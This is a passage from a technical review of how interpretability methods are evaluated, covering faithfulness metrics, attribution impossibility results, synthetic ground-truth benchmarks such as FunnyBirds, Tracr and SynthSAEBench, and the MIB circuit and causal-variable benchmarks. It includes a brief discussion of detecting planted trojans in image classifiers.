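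Another way to evaluate a metric is to measure its diagnosticity, which *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines as the probability that the metric favours explanation *u* over *v* when *u* is more faithful. This requires pairs whose true order is known, and according to Shanklin and colleagues, the study used random explanations as the less faithful ones. A metric that scores well can distinguish an explanation from noise, but comprehensiveness and sufficiency could both score well and still disagree about which of two plausible explanations is more faithful.

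Incomplete specification doesn't explain all the disagreement, though. Someone who asks why a model classified a photograph as a frog has no reason to care whether the test replaces pixels with the average colour or random colours. Yet that choice changed which method ranked first in Tomsett and colleagues' experiments. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of replacement may be a source of measurement error in some settings. It seems fair to call the metric unreliable in a case like this.

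A 2025 paper by Azzolin and colleagues suggests that faithfulness may not be "a sensible design goal" for some graph neural networks (models that process linked items). The evidence on metrics supports the narrower conclusion that faithfulness is not a usable goal until someone specifies the claim to be tested. Similarly, Azzolin and colleagues recommend choosing a metric's parameters to suit the task.

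### Credit-denial notices in the United States

US lenders who deny someone credit must give notice of the "principal reasons". Shanklin and colleagues use these notices to test how far a practical setting can complete the specification. The official interpretation of the rules requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so faithfulness is in effect a legal requirement. But lenders don't have to say how a factor counted against the applicant, and the rules don't prescribe one method for selecting reasons.

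In 2022 Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a method based on Shapley values. It compares the applicant's score with that of an approved reference applicant, divides the difference among the factors, and lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this method is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores best on a variant of faithfulness correlation. They also ask whether the setting justifies the choices built into that metric.

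The rules for lenders' denial notices strongly favour a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice has to explain why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, and one purpose of the law is to show applicants where they fell short. One example method in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues' method permits such a reference, but their illustration used a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

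The setting doesn't specify how to treat factors that work in combination. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently of the other factors.

| Factor | Share under the Shapley method | Reduction in risk from correcting this factor alone |
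|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. If the credit-use figure was a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it, although correcting it would help more than fixing either named factor. But ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also mislead. Suppose a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either factor.

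The case therefore only partly supports the idea that context can settle which metric to use. In practice, the lender makes the remaining choice, which affects the reasons the applicant sees. Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting the specification and its justification, which would at least let an auditor challenge it.

### What attribution scores cannot show

Applicants may read a credit notice as advice about what to change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores do not in general support that kind of reading. Their result covers every attribution method with two properties. One is completeness, the adding-up rule that SHAP scores follow, with the baseline taken as the model's average output over a set of inputs:

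Σⱼ φⱼ = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)].

The other is linearity, which means that if a model only adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the same score as it would alone.

A model with one feature shows the problem. Suppose a loan model uses only income and gives an applicant a 50% chance of approval, the same as its average over the baseline. Completeness then requires the score for income to be zero. But near the applicant's income, the chance of approval could be rising, falling or flat, as long as the model's outputs at other incomes keep the average at 50%. So we can't infer from the zero what a small rise in income would do. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features.

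The theorem concerns a user who relies on a feature's score to decide between two possible behaviours near an input, such as whether an X-ray classifier responds to a watermark or ignores it. For any rule the user follows,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

If the rule is guaranteed to have at least a 90% chance of flagging any model that responds to the watermark, its guaranteed chance of clearing any model that ignores the watermark can be at most 10%, which is no better than guessing.

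This is a worst-case result for model classes as flexible as neural networks, and attribution methods might do better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used each method's attributions to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

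The theorem still allows some attributions to be useful. All the methods tested give correct answers for linear models, and a gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change. SHAP scores still add up to the difference from the baseline, as completeness requires. The same scores can therefore answer one question accurately and be uninformative about another, which fits the view that faithfulness depends on the claim. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, that scores for separate features can fail even on very simple functions if some features are correlated. It also gives a positive result for scores assigned to groups of features.

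Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a more direct approach for users who know exactly what they want to find out: change the input many times and observe the output. In their example, which has ten watermark pixels and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in the pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. In the worst case, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach would be impractical for every pixel in a photograph.

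## What can be tested when the right answer is planted?

Researchers who build a test case can know its correct explanation in advance and check an interpretability method's answer against it. They can build the data a model learns from, the model itself, or the activations a method analyses. A model trained normally on artificial data may still learn something unexpected, so the right answer is uncertain. Building the model or activations by hand makes the right answer more certain, but the result resembles real models less.

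### Synthetic images

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used computer-generated pictures of three to ten coloured objects on a grey surface. A neural network answers questions about them, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. Only one object matters for that question, so a good heatmap should highlight the sphere and little else. The main score is the share of the heatmap's total relevance that falls on the right object:

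mass accuracy = *R*(target) / *R*(whole image).

A second score, rank accuracy, takes the *K* highest-scoring pixels, where *K* is the size of the target in pixels, and counts the share that lie on it. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions like the one about the sphere, and 100,000 complex ones that can involve several objects. These are some of the mass accuracies on simple questions that the network answered correctly:

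| Method | Relevance on the target object | Relevance on any object |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 |

LRP passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons in proportion to their contributions. Integrated Gradients kept almost all its relevance off the background but put more of it on the wrong objects.

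These results contradict those of the model-randomisation test, which Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backprop failed. Arras and colleagues suspect that the randomisation test and ROAR are unreliable because they change the model or its data. About four-fifths of the relevance that Guided Backprop put on objects fell on the right one. An edge detector that ignored the question could not achieve this, so Guided Backprop's good result here can't come just from tracing the outlines of objects.

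The scores are probably higher than users could expect in practice, because Arras and colleagues tuned each method on the benchmark and reported its best version. When they used a black image as the starting point for Integrated Gradients, as its inventors had done, its mass accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.27. Users explaining an ordinary model don't have a known right answer that would let them detect such a bad setting.

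*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) gives a less favourable picture of attribution methods. It uses small, generated grey images that contain T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. The important pixels are those where the shapes can appear. The benchmark has four tasks, one of which a linear model can solve, and three kinds of background. Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on three types of model and compared them with baselines that ignore the model, including random scores and edge detectors. Popular methods often failed to do significantly better than these baselines.

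### Features in the data and features the model uses

The main objection to synthetic data is that the model may not use every feature that is relevant in the data. A network might distinguish a T from an L using only one corner. A faithful heatmap would then highlight only that corner and appear to miss most of the answer. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this and choose scores that put little weight on omissions. On one of them, which is essentially mass accuracy, a heatmap gets a perfect score if it highlights any part of the shape and nothing else, even if that part is a corner the network doesn't use.

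A model can also use features that are uninformative on their own, as in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, where it could use them to cancel noise. Suppose one pixel contains the brightness of the shape plus some background noise, *x*₁ = *s* + *n*, and a neighbouring pixel contains only the noise, *x*₂ = *n*. The neighbour on its own contains no information about the shape, but a model can subtract it to remove the noise, since *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *s*. Statisticians call *x*₂ a suppressor variable. In photographs, parts of the background that show the general lighting can act as suppressor variables.

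*XAI-TRIS* smooths its image backgrounds to create suppressors. Clark and colleagues count it as an error when a method highlights one, because they consider a feature important only if it is associated with the right answer. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for such benchmarks, also reports that highlighting suppressors lowers a method's score. But *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), which uses the same images, notes that a model can use suppressor pixels to remove noise from the signal. If the model does this, a heatmap that leaves those pixels out is unfaithful.

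Whether this is a flaw depends on what the heatmap is for. A highlighted suppressor would mislead a doctor who wants to know which parts of a scan are related to a disease, but an engineer who wants to know what will change the model's output needs to see it. *XAI-TRIS* suits the doctor's question better, so a low score on it is weak evidence that a method misrepresents the model.

Arras and colleagues tried to check that the network uses the object marked as the answer by scoring questions about colour separately. The network can find the answer to these questions only on the object itself, so it must have used that object. LRP scored 0.87 on them, against 0.85 on all simple questions, and the ranking of the methods hardly changed. This supports treating the target object as the answer for the other questions too, though the network could still judge an object's shape from its shadow, which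 the answer key doesn't include.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) met the objection more directly in *FunnyBirds* by measuring what the model uses. They created 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail. To find out how important the beak was to a model, they rendered the same bird without a beak and recorded how far the score for its species fell. The training set also contained birds with missing parts, so removing a part didn't produce an unfamiliar kind of image, as covering part of a photograph with a grey patch would.

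They then compare the size of each drop with the importance that the explanation gives to that part. If ρ is the rank correlation between the two, averaged over the test images, the score is

correctness = (1 + ρ)/2,

so 0.5 means no relationship. Correctness was a weakness of all 24 combinations of method and model that they tested. The methods tended to find the important areas but could not reliably rank them. Hesse and colleagues suggest that a heatmap may simply be too crude a summary of the model.

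Hesse and colleagues remove one part at a time, so their answer key can miss parts that substitute for each other. Other tests of this kind have the same limitation. They acknowledge that treating the parts separately is a simplification, but most attribution methods also give each part a separate score.

### Transformers with known circuits

Building a model directly, rather than training it, avoids uncertainty about what it learned. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The programs are written in a language called RASP. Operations that act on each position separately become the blocks between attention layers, and operations that move information between positions become attention heads.

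One program computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the compiled model first marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages these marks over all positions up to the current one, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Twelve of the 14 dimensions in the model's activations hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fractions, so researchers know exactly where each quantity is.

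Most of the weights in a compiled model are zero, and each quantity has its own dimensions, whereas trained models seem to store many features in overlapping directions. A method that works on compiled models may therefore fail on trained ones.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits. Of these circuits, 85 came from compiled programs, and one was a simplified version of the circuit for the Mary-and-John task. The training procedure combines three requirements:

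- The model has to give the right output on ordinary inputs.
- If researchers replace the activation of a circuit component with its value on another input, the output has to change exactly as it would in the intended algorithm.
- If they do the same to a component outside the circuit, the output has to stay correct.

Gupta and colleagues added the last requirement to an existing method. Without it, components outside the circuit still affected the output, so the planted answer was wrong. Adding it made those components nearly inert when the team replaced their activations with average values or with activations from other inputs, but some still had an effect when the team set their activations to zero (zero ablation). Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be "entirely true", though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

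The usual score for a method on these models is AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of the models. ACDC, which removes connections in turn and keeps those that noticeably affect the output, beat a method that learns which components to switch off (*p* ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons, which relied mainly on circuits found by hand, had not found a clear difference between the two. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG, a version of attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps between two inputs.

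Mueller and colleagues trained a similar model for *MIB*, with six layers of four attention heads each. Their results include a surprise:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching with average values | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 |

Attribution patching is an approximation of exact patching, yet it did far better. Mueller and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

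Neither reason seems enough to explain a score this low. Having few examples should make the ranking noisier and move the score towards 0.5, not well below it, and attribution patching also treats each connection separately. A score of 0.28 means that exact patching tended to rank the circuit's connections below the others, which suggests a systematic cause. However, the result comes from one small model, on which even random scores missed 0.5 by 0.06.

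### Activations made from known features

Testing a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires many features, but the *InterpBench* models each perform one task and have few. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, therefore dispense with the language model and generate activations directly. Their standard dataset, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 features, each with a known direction *d*ᵢ in a space of only 768 dimensions. An activation is

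*a* = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + *b*,

where *c*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, usually zero, and *b* is a constant. About 34 features are active at a time.

The dataset imitates several things that make the task hard for SAEs. Feature directions overlap because there are far more features than dimensions. Some features tend to occur together. The dataset also arranges 10,880 of its features into 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, just as something can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog. Features with the same parent exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" do.

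Two scores measure how well an SAE recovers the known features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit that uses this dataset to check other SAE metrics, calls them GT-MCC and GT-F1, where GT stands for ground truth. GT-MCC compares directions. It pairs each of the SAE's directions *w*ⱼ with a different known direction so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages over the pairs:

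GT-MCC = (1/*m*) Σ |*w*ⱼ · *d*ᵢ|,

where *m* is the number of pairs and all directions have length 1. A value of 1 means that the paired directions line up perfectly.

GT-F1 measures whether the SAE's features are active at the right times. For each one, researchers find the best-matching known feature and calculate

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose an SAE feature is active on 100 inputs. The known feature is present in 80 of those inputs and in 160 inputs overall. Precision is then 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62. GT-F1 is the average F1 over all the SAE's features.

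Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE with 4,096 features each. The best GT-F1 was about 0.88, while simple probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974. The probes had an advantage because SAEs receive no labels, but their success shows that the information could be recovered. The features here are directions by design, so the SAEs' lower scores can't be explained by the common excuse that real models may not store features as directions.

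Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct the activation from small subsets of their features as well as from all of them, had the highest recovery scores (GT-F1 and GT-MCC) but reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one by one and subtract each before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but recovered the known features badly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the directions overlap more, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations even better, while both recovery scores fell. These SAEs seem to exploit accidental overlaps between directions. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. This would be hard to establish on a language model, because nobody knows its true features.

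### Planted faults

Researchers can also plant a fault and see whether a method helps people find it. A trojan is a hidden behaviour trained into a model so that a certain trigger produces a chosen output. For instance, an image classifier might label any photograph that contains a particular sticker as a goldfish. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of 12 trojans of three types and tested whether interpretability tools could help people discover the triggers.

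Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods and seven methods that synthesise new inputs to reveal what a model responds to. The attribution results showed how difficult the task was. They argue that many interpretability tools rarely find unknown bugs partly because the tools study a model's behaviour on a particular dataset. If no photograph in the dataset contains the sticker, no heatmap of those photographs can highlight it. Synthesis methods do not have this limitation.

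Trojans largely avoid the objection about data and models, because researchers can add the trigger to an image and confirm that the model uses it. But finding the trigger does not explain how the model detects it.

### Do the results carry over to natural models?

Artificial models with planted answers can arguably be used to rule out bad methods, even though success on them may not carry over to naturally trained models. Gupta and colleagues accept that their models are tiny and that each performs only one task, but argue that a method that cannot find the right circuit even there will not find it in a large language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly call their benchmark a "lower-bound test".

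The reply holds only if the artificial case is easier in every way that matters, and it may not be. Gupta and colleagues found that their models had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the models until they matched the intended circuits perfectly. The small gradients could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly, and if so, the failure is weak evidence about how those methods perform on ordinary models. Exact patching gives another reason for doubt, since it scored worse than random on *MIB*'s planted circuit but was the best method, by a different measure, on the same task in GPT-2 small.

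Some direct evidence suggests that the artificial cases are realistic. Gupta and colleagues removed the components that ACDC rejected and measured the remaining accuracy at different thresholds. Their models' results were closer than the compiled models' to those of normally trained models. SynthSAEBench-16k reproduces several patterns from language models, including the good features and poor reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs. Its designers had to guess how many features real models have and how strongly they are correlated, but the main pattern persisted when they varied many of the settings. One exception was that the oldest type of SAE had the best GT-MCC when they made the features' strengths vary more.

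Results do not always carry over even between artificial cases. In *FunnyBirds*, the ranking of attribution methods changed with the network they explained, although the birds were the same. The most direct evidence against transfer is still the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, whose tools helped with planted behaviours but not natural ones.

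## How are circuits and causal variables benchmarked?

Researchers mostly compare methods for finding circuits and causal variables on *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues released in April 2025. It has a separate track for each. A causal variable is a quantity in a hypothesised algorithm, such as the carried digit in addition, that the model may represent somewhere in its activations. Apart from one model with a planted circuit, MIB uses ordinary trained language models, whose correct circuits and variables are unknown, so the scores depend on interventions.

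### Tasks, models and altered inputs

Both tracks use the same four tasks:

| Task | Example | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "…John gave an apple to" | 40,000 |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | About 75,000 |
| Multiple choice | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four options | 260 |
| ARC science questions | Grade-school science, with four options | About 7,500, in an easy and a hard set |

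Mueller and colleagues chose the first two tasks because many researchers had studied them, and the last two because few had. Methods developed on the same few tasks may work only on those tasks. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, all small by current standards. The benchmark leaves out model-task pairs in which the model can't do the task, such as GPT-2 small on addition, since there would be no successful behaviour to explain.

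Every example comes with fixed counterfactual inputs, which are altered versions of the example used for activation patching. For a multiple-choice question, a counterfactual might reorder the options or label them with different letters. To get an official score, entrants upload their circuits or features, and the benchmark's server runs them on the private test set.

### How MIB scores a circuit

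To test a circuit, MIB leaves its components alone and patches everything else with values from the counterfactual input. Let *m* be the lead, in logits, of the right answer over the answer to the counterfactual input. If *C* is the circuit, *N* the whole model and ∅ the empty circuit, with every component patched, the circuit's faithfulness is

*f* = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)].

Suppose the whole model favours "Mary" by 3.5, while the empty circuit favours "John" by 1.5, so *m*(∅) = −1.5. A circuit that favours "Mary" by 2.5 then has *f* = (2.5 + 1.5) / (3.5 + 1.5) = 0.8.

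Most methods give a score to every connection, or edge, in the model, and a researcher who wants a circuit has to decide how many of the top edges to keep. MIB avoids this choice by measuring *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If *C*ₖ is the circuit that contains a proportion *k* of the edges, the two summary scores are

CPR = ∫ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k* and CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*, for *k* from 0 to 1.

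CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of *f*, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and the line at 1, and zero is best.

When a circuit outperforms the full model, its CPR improves but its CMD gets worse. A circuit that favours "Mary" by 4.5 has *f* = 1.2, which can happen if it leaves out components that push towards the wrong name. If *f* stays at 1.2 for all sizes between 20% and 50%, this range adds 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36 to CPR and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to CMD. A circuit that matches the model exactly would add 0.30 to CPR and nothing to CMD.

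Mueller and colleagues keep both scores because researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different aims. Some wanted to find the components that help the model do a task, which CPR measures. Others wanted to find all the components that affect the answer, including those that make it worse, and CMD suits that aim.

These are some of the CMD results:

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen, names | Llama, arithmetic | Llama, hard science |
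|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients, whole components | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

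EAP-IG (attribution patching with integrated gradients) had the best average CMD and CPR when it averaged over inputs, but plain attribution patching had a lower (better) CMD on the hard science questions. Exact patching was best on GPT-2 small but did poorly on Qwen and was too slow for the larger models. Methods that select whole components did badly partly because MIB counts each component as all of its outgoing edges, so their circuits reach the size limit quickly.

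If *f* for random circuits stays near zero until the circuit contains half the model, and then rises in a straight line to 1, CMD is about 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

### Swapping one variable

Finding a circuit shows which parts of a model matter, but not what they represent. For the causal variable track, researchers write down an algorithm the model might be using and try to find one of the algorithm's variables in the model's activations.

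To add 17 and 25, the schoolbook algorithm adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2, and carries 1. It then adds 1 + 2 + 1 to get 4 in the tens column, which gives 42. In the counterfactual sum, 30 + 47, the units add up to 7, so the carry is 0. If we rerun the algorithm on 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, the units digit is still 2, but the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the answer is 32.

This is an interchange intervention on the algorithm. Researchers then do the same to the language model, running it on 17 + 25 and replacing the features that supposedly hold the carry with their values from 30 + 47. If the model now answers 32, that is evidence that those features hold the carry. Neither sum equals 32, so the model is unlikely to give that answer merely because the intervention disrupted it or copied over the other sum's answer. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share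 of input pairs for which the model and the algorithm give the same output after their swaps.

The features may be single neurons or directions. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions as follows:

1. Choose a layer and a token, and decide how many directions the variable may occupy.
2. Start with random directions at right angles to one another.
3. Run the language model on both inputs, and replace the base activation's component along those directions with the counterfactual activation's.
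4. Let the model finish its computation, and measure how much probability it gives to the algorithm's answer (32 in the example).
5. Adjust the directions by gradient descent to raise that probability, leaving the model's own parameters unchanged, and repeat with other pairs.

With a single direction *w* of length 1, the swap turns the base activation *h*_b into

*h*′ = *h*_b + [(*h*_c − *h*_b) · *w*] *w*,

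where *h*_c is the activation on the counterfactual input. For example, if *w* = (0.6, 0.8), *h*_b = (2, 1) and *h*_c = (1, −2), the two activations have components of 2 and −1 along *w*. The swap therefore moves the base activation by −3 along *w*, to (0.2, −1.4). Everything at right angles to *w* stays as it was.

### Which features did best?

For this track, MIB adds a fifth task from RAVEL, an earlier benchmark that tests whether a method can separate several facts about the same thing. The MIB version covers the country, continent and language of cities. If researchers replace the continent features for Paris with those for Tokyo, the model should say that Paris is in Asia but still say that it is in France. Half of the test prompts ask about the changed attribute and half about another one, so replacing the whole activation does badly because it changes all the facts at once.

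The multiple-choice tasks similarly require separating the answer's position from its letter. Suppose the base question has options A to D and the answer is D, while the counterfactual question has options M, R, T and Z and the answer is R. If researchers swap in the counterfactual answer's position, the model should output "B", the second letter in the base question. If they swap in its letter, the model should output "R".

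The table gives the average IIA in percent, with the best layer in brackets:

| Features | Answer position, Gemma | Continent, Gemma | Carry, Gemma | Carry, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 79 (96) | 75 (84) | 31 (37) | 52 (66) |
| Neurons | 56 (76) | 63 (65) | 33 (45) | 52 (64) |
| Principal components | 55 (74) | 63 (65) | 33 (45) | 47 (61) |
| SAE features | 48 (57) | 64 (70) | 32 (46) | 41 (60) |
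| Whole activation | 43 (69) | 48 (64) | 30 (36) | 35 (46) |

DAS generally did best, unsurprisingly, since it was the only method that used the hypothesised algorithm to construct its features. The others used the algorithm only to choose among ready-made features. The comparison between neurons and SAE features is therefore fairer, and SAE features did no better than neurons and usually slightly worse. This is disappointing for a method meant to find better units than neurons, although the comparison covered only variables that researchers had already thought of.

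No method convincingly found the carry. The swap should change the answer in all of one half of the test pairs, and in about half of the other half, which are random. A swap that never changed anything would therefore score about 25%, and no method averaged much more than that on Gemma. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may add numbers without using a carry, or may store it in a form that directions cannot capture. A low IIA score doesn't show whether the variable is missing or the method failed to find it.

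### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting language models used MIB for a competition in 2025. Four teams entered ten methods, as Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Three teams worked on circuits and one on causal variables.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing circuit methods. Their best entry averaged the edge scores from three versions of attribution patching and from edge pruning, a slower method that trains a mask to switch edges off. They initialized the mask with attribution scores to save time. On the private test set, the entry had an average CPR of 1.83, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG, and both had a CMD of 0.03. They tested only three model-task pairs.

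A team led by Nikankin improved how edges are selected after scoring. They noticed that an edge could seem helpful in one sample of the data and harmful in another, so they resampled the data many times and dropped edges whose scores had an unstable sign. This gave some of the lowest CMD scores, such as 0.01 for Qwen on the names task, but it scored 0.45 for Llama on multiple choice, where plain attribution patching scored 0.09. The third team, led by Brunello, scored whole paths from input to output. This worked well for GPT-2 small on the names task (CMD 0.02) but badly for Qwen (0.57). Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner and that the best method seems to depend on the metric.

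The gains on causal variables were larger. Hirlimann and colleagues extended DAS with non-linear functions during training. On RAVEL with Llama, their simpler version raised average IIA from 75% to 84% for continents, from 58% to 70% for countries and from 63% to 72% for languages. On the carry variable, it scored 53%, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS.

The circuit results contain an oddity that matters for anyone reading the leaderboard. The area between a curve and 1 can't be smaller than the difference between the area under the curve and 1, so for any one family of circuits

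CMD ≥ |1 − CPR|.

If both scores came from the same circuit, a CPR of 1.83 would therefore imply a CMD of at least 0.83. The entry's CMD was 0.03, so the scores must come from different circuits. Most likely, the evaluation ranks edges by their signed scores for CPR, which leaves out the harmful ones, and by absolute size for CMD, which keeps them. A method that leads on both metrics has produced useful edge scores, but it hasn't found a single circuit that does well on both.

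### Should a circuit outperform its model?

By September 2026, the top method on the official leaderboard averaged 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) introduced this method in *Matryoshka attribution*. At each training step, it picks a circuit size at random, patches everything outside the circuit and adjusts the components' scores to make the remaining lead as large as possible. Over many steps, it learns an ordering of components that works for all circuit sizes. CPR is essentially the average lead over all sizes, rescaled, so the method is trained to maximize almost exactly what the benchmark measures.

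That makes it a very good solution to the problem as MIB defines it, but a CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer several times more strongly than the model does. By the inequality above, the same circuits would have an average CMD of at least 4.6, far worse than random circuits. They are poor descriptions of how the model normally behaves, though they might be useful for strengthening a behaviour.

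Arora and colleagues point out two flaws in CPR. Logit differences have no upper limit, so a very high *f* at some sizes can hide a low one at others. Large circuits also dominate the area, because seven of the ten sizes MIB tests are 10% of the model or less and together cover only a tenth of the scale. A random ordering scores about 0.25 because *f* has to reach 1 when the circuit includes everything. Arora and colleagues propose a score called compactness, which measures how often the circuit still ranks the right answer above the wrong one. This rate can't exceed 100%, and it is averaged over a logarithmic scale of sizes, so that going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 10% to 20%.

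Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, add measures of what happens when researchers remove the circuit, which MIB doesn't test. "Kill" is the share of performance lost when they patch the circuit itself. "Net" subtracts the damage to other tasks:

net = min(1, kill on this task) − average of max(0, kill on each other task).

If patching a circuit removes 90% of the performance on the names task and an average of 30% on other tasks, the net score is 0.6. A set of components that the model needs for every task would score close to zero, however faithful it was.

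Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show why patching components one at a time can rank them wrongly. In GPT-2 small, the name movers had a measured effect of only 0.14, against 0.74 for the backup heads that take over from them. They repeated the measurement while holding varying sets of later components at their normal values, which stops those components from compensating. The name movers then scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. A circuit method based on this idea did better than Arora and colleagues' released circuits on kill, net and CMD, so there is still no single best method after the shared task.

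*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that *MIB* and similar datasets also test only whether methods can locate a circuit. The locations are fairly coarse. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that MIB's circuits consist of attention heads and whole blocks, while some newer methods trace individual neurons.

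### Does the score describe the circuit or the ablation?

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. Among other things, the studies differed in whether they ablated components or edges, which replacement values they used, and whether they ablated at every token.

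These choices changed the score of the best-known circuit, the one for the apple sentence in GPT-2 small. It originally scored 87% of the model's lead. Miller and colleagues got a median score well over 100% when they ablated edges at specific tokens instead of whole components. That method best matches the circuit's original description. Scores were lower when they patched with values from single sentences instead of averages, or ablated at every token instead of specific ones.

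Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the score. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's leads are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the percentages for each sentence, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. In the real data, some sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can have a good average score and still be far off on many individual inputs.

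Even when a model's circuit is known, which edges belong in it can depend on how they are tested. Miller and colleagues studied a compiled model that computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". One of its edges gives an attention head only the position of each letter. Positions are the same for every input, so patching this edge with values from another input changes nothing, and the edge seems unnecessary. Setting it to zero removes the position information and breaks the model. Earlier researchers had counted the edge as part of the true circuit and penalized discovery methods for missing it, although those methods used patching. When Miller and colleagues removed the edge from the true circuit, all three methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

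They recommend deciding first what the circuit should explain. Zero ablation suits someone who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that makes GPT-2 small output a name at all. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences suits someone who takes that mechanism for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name.

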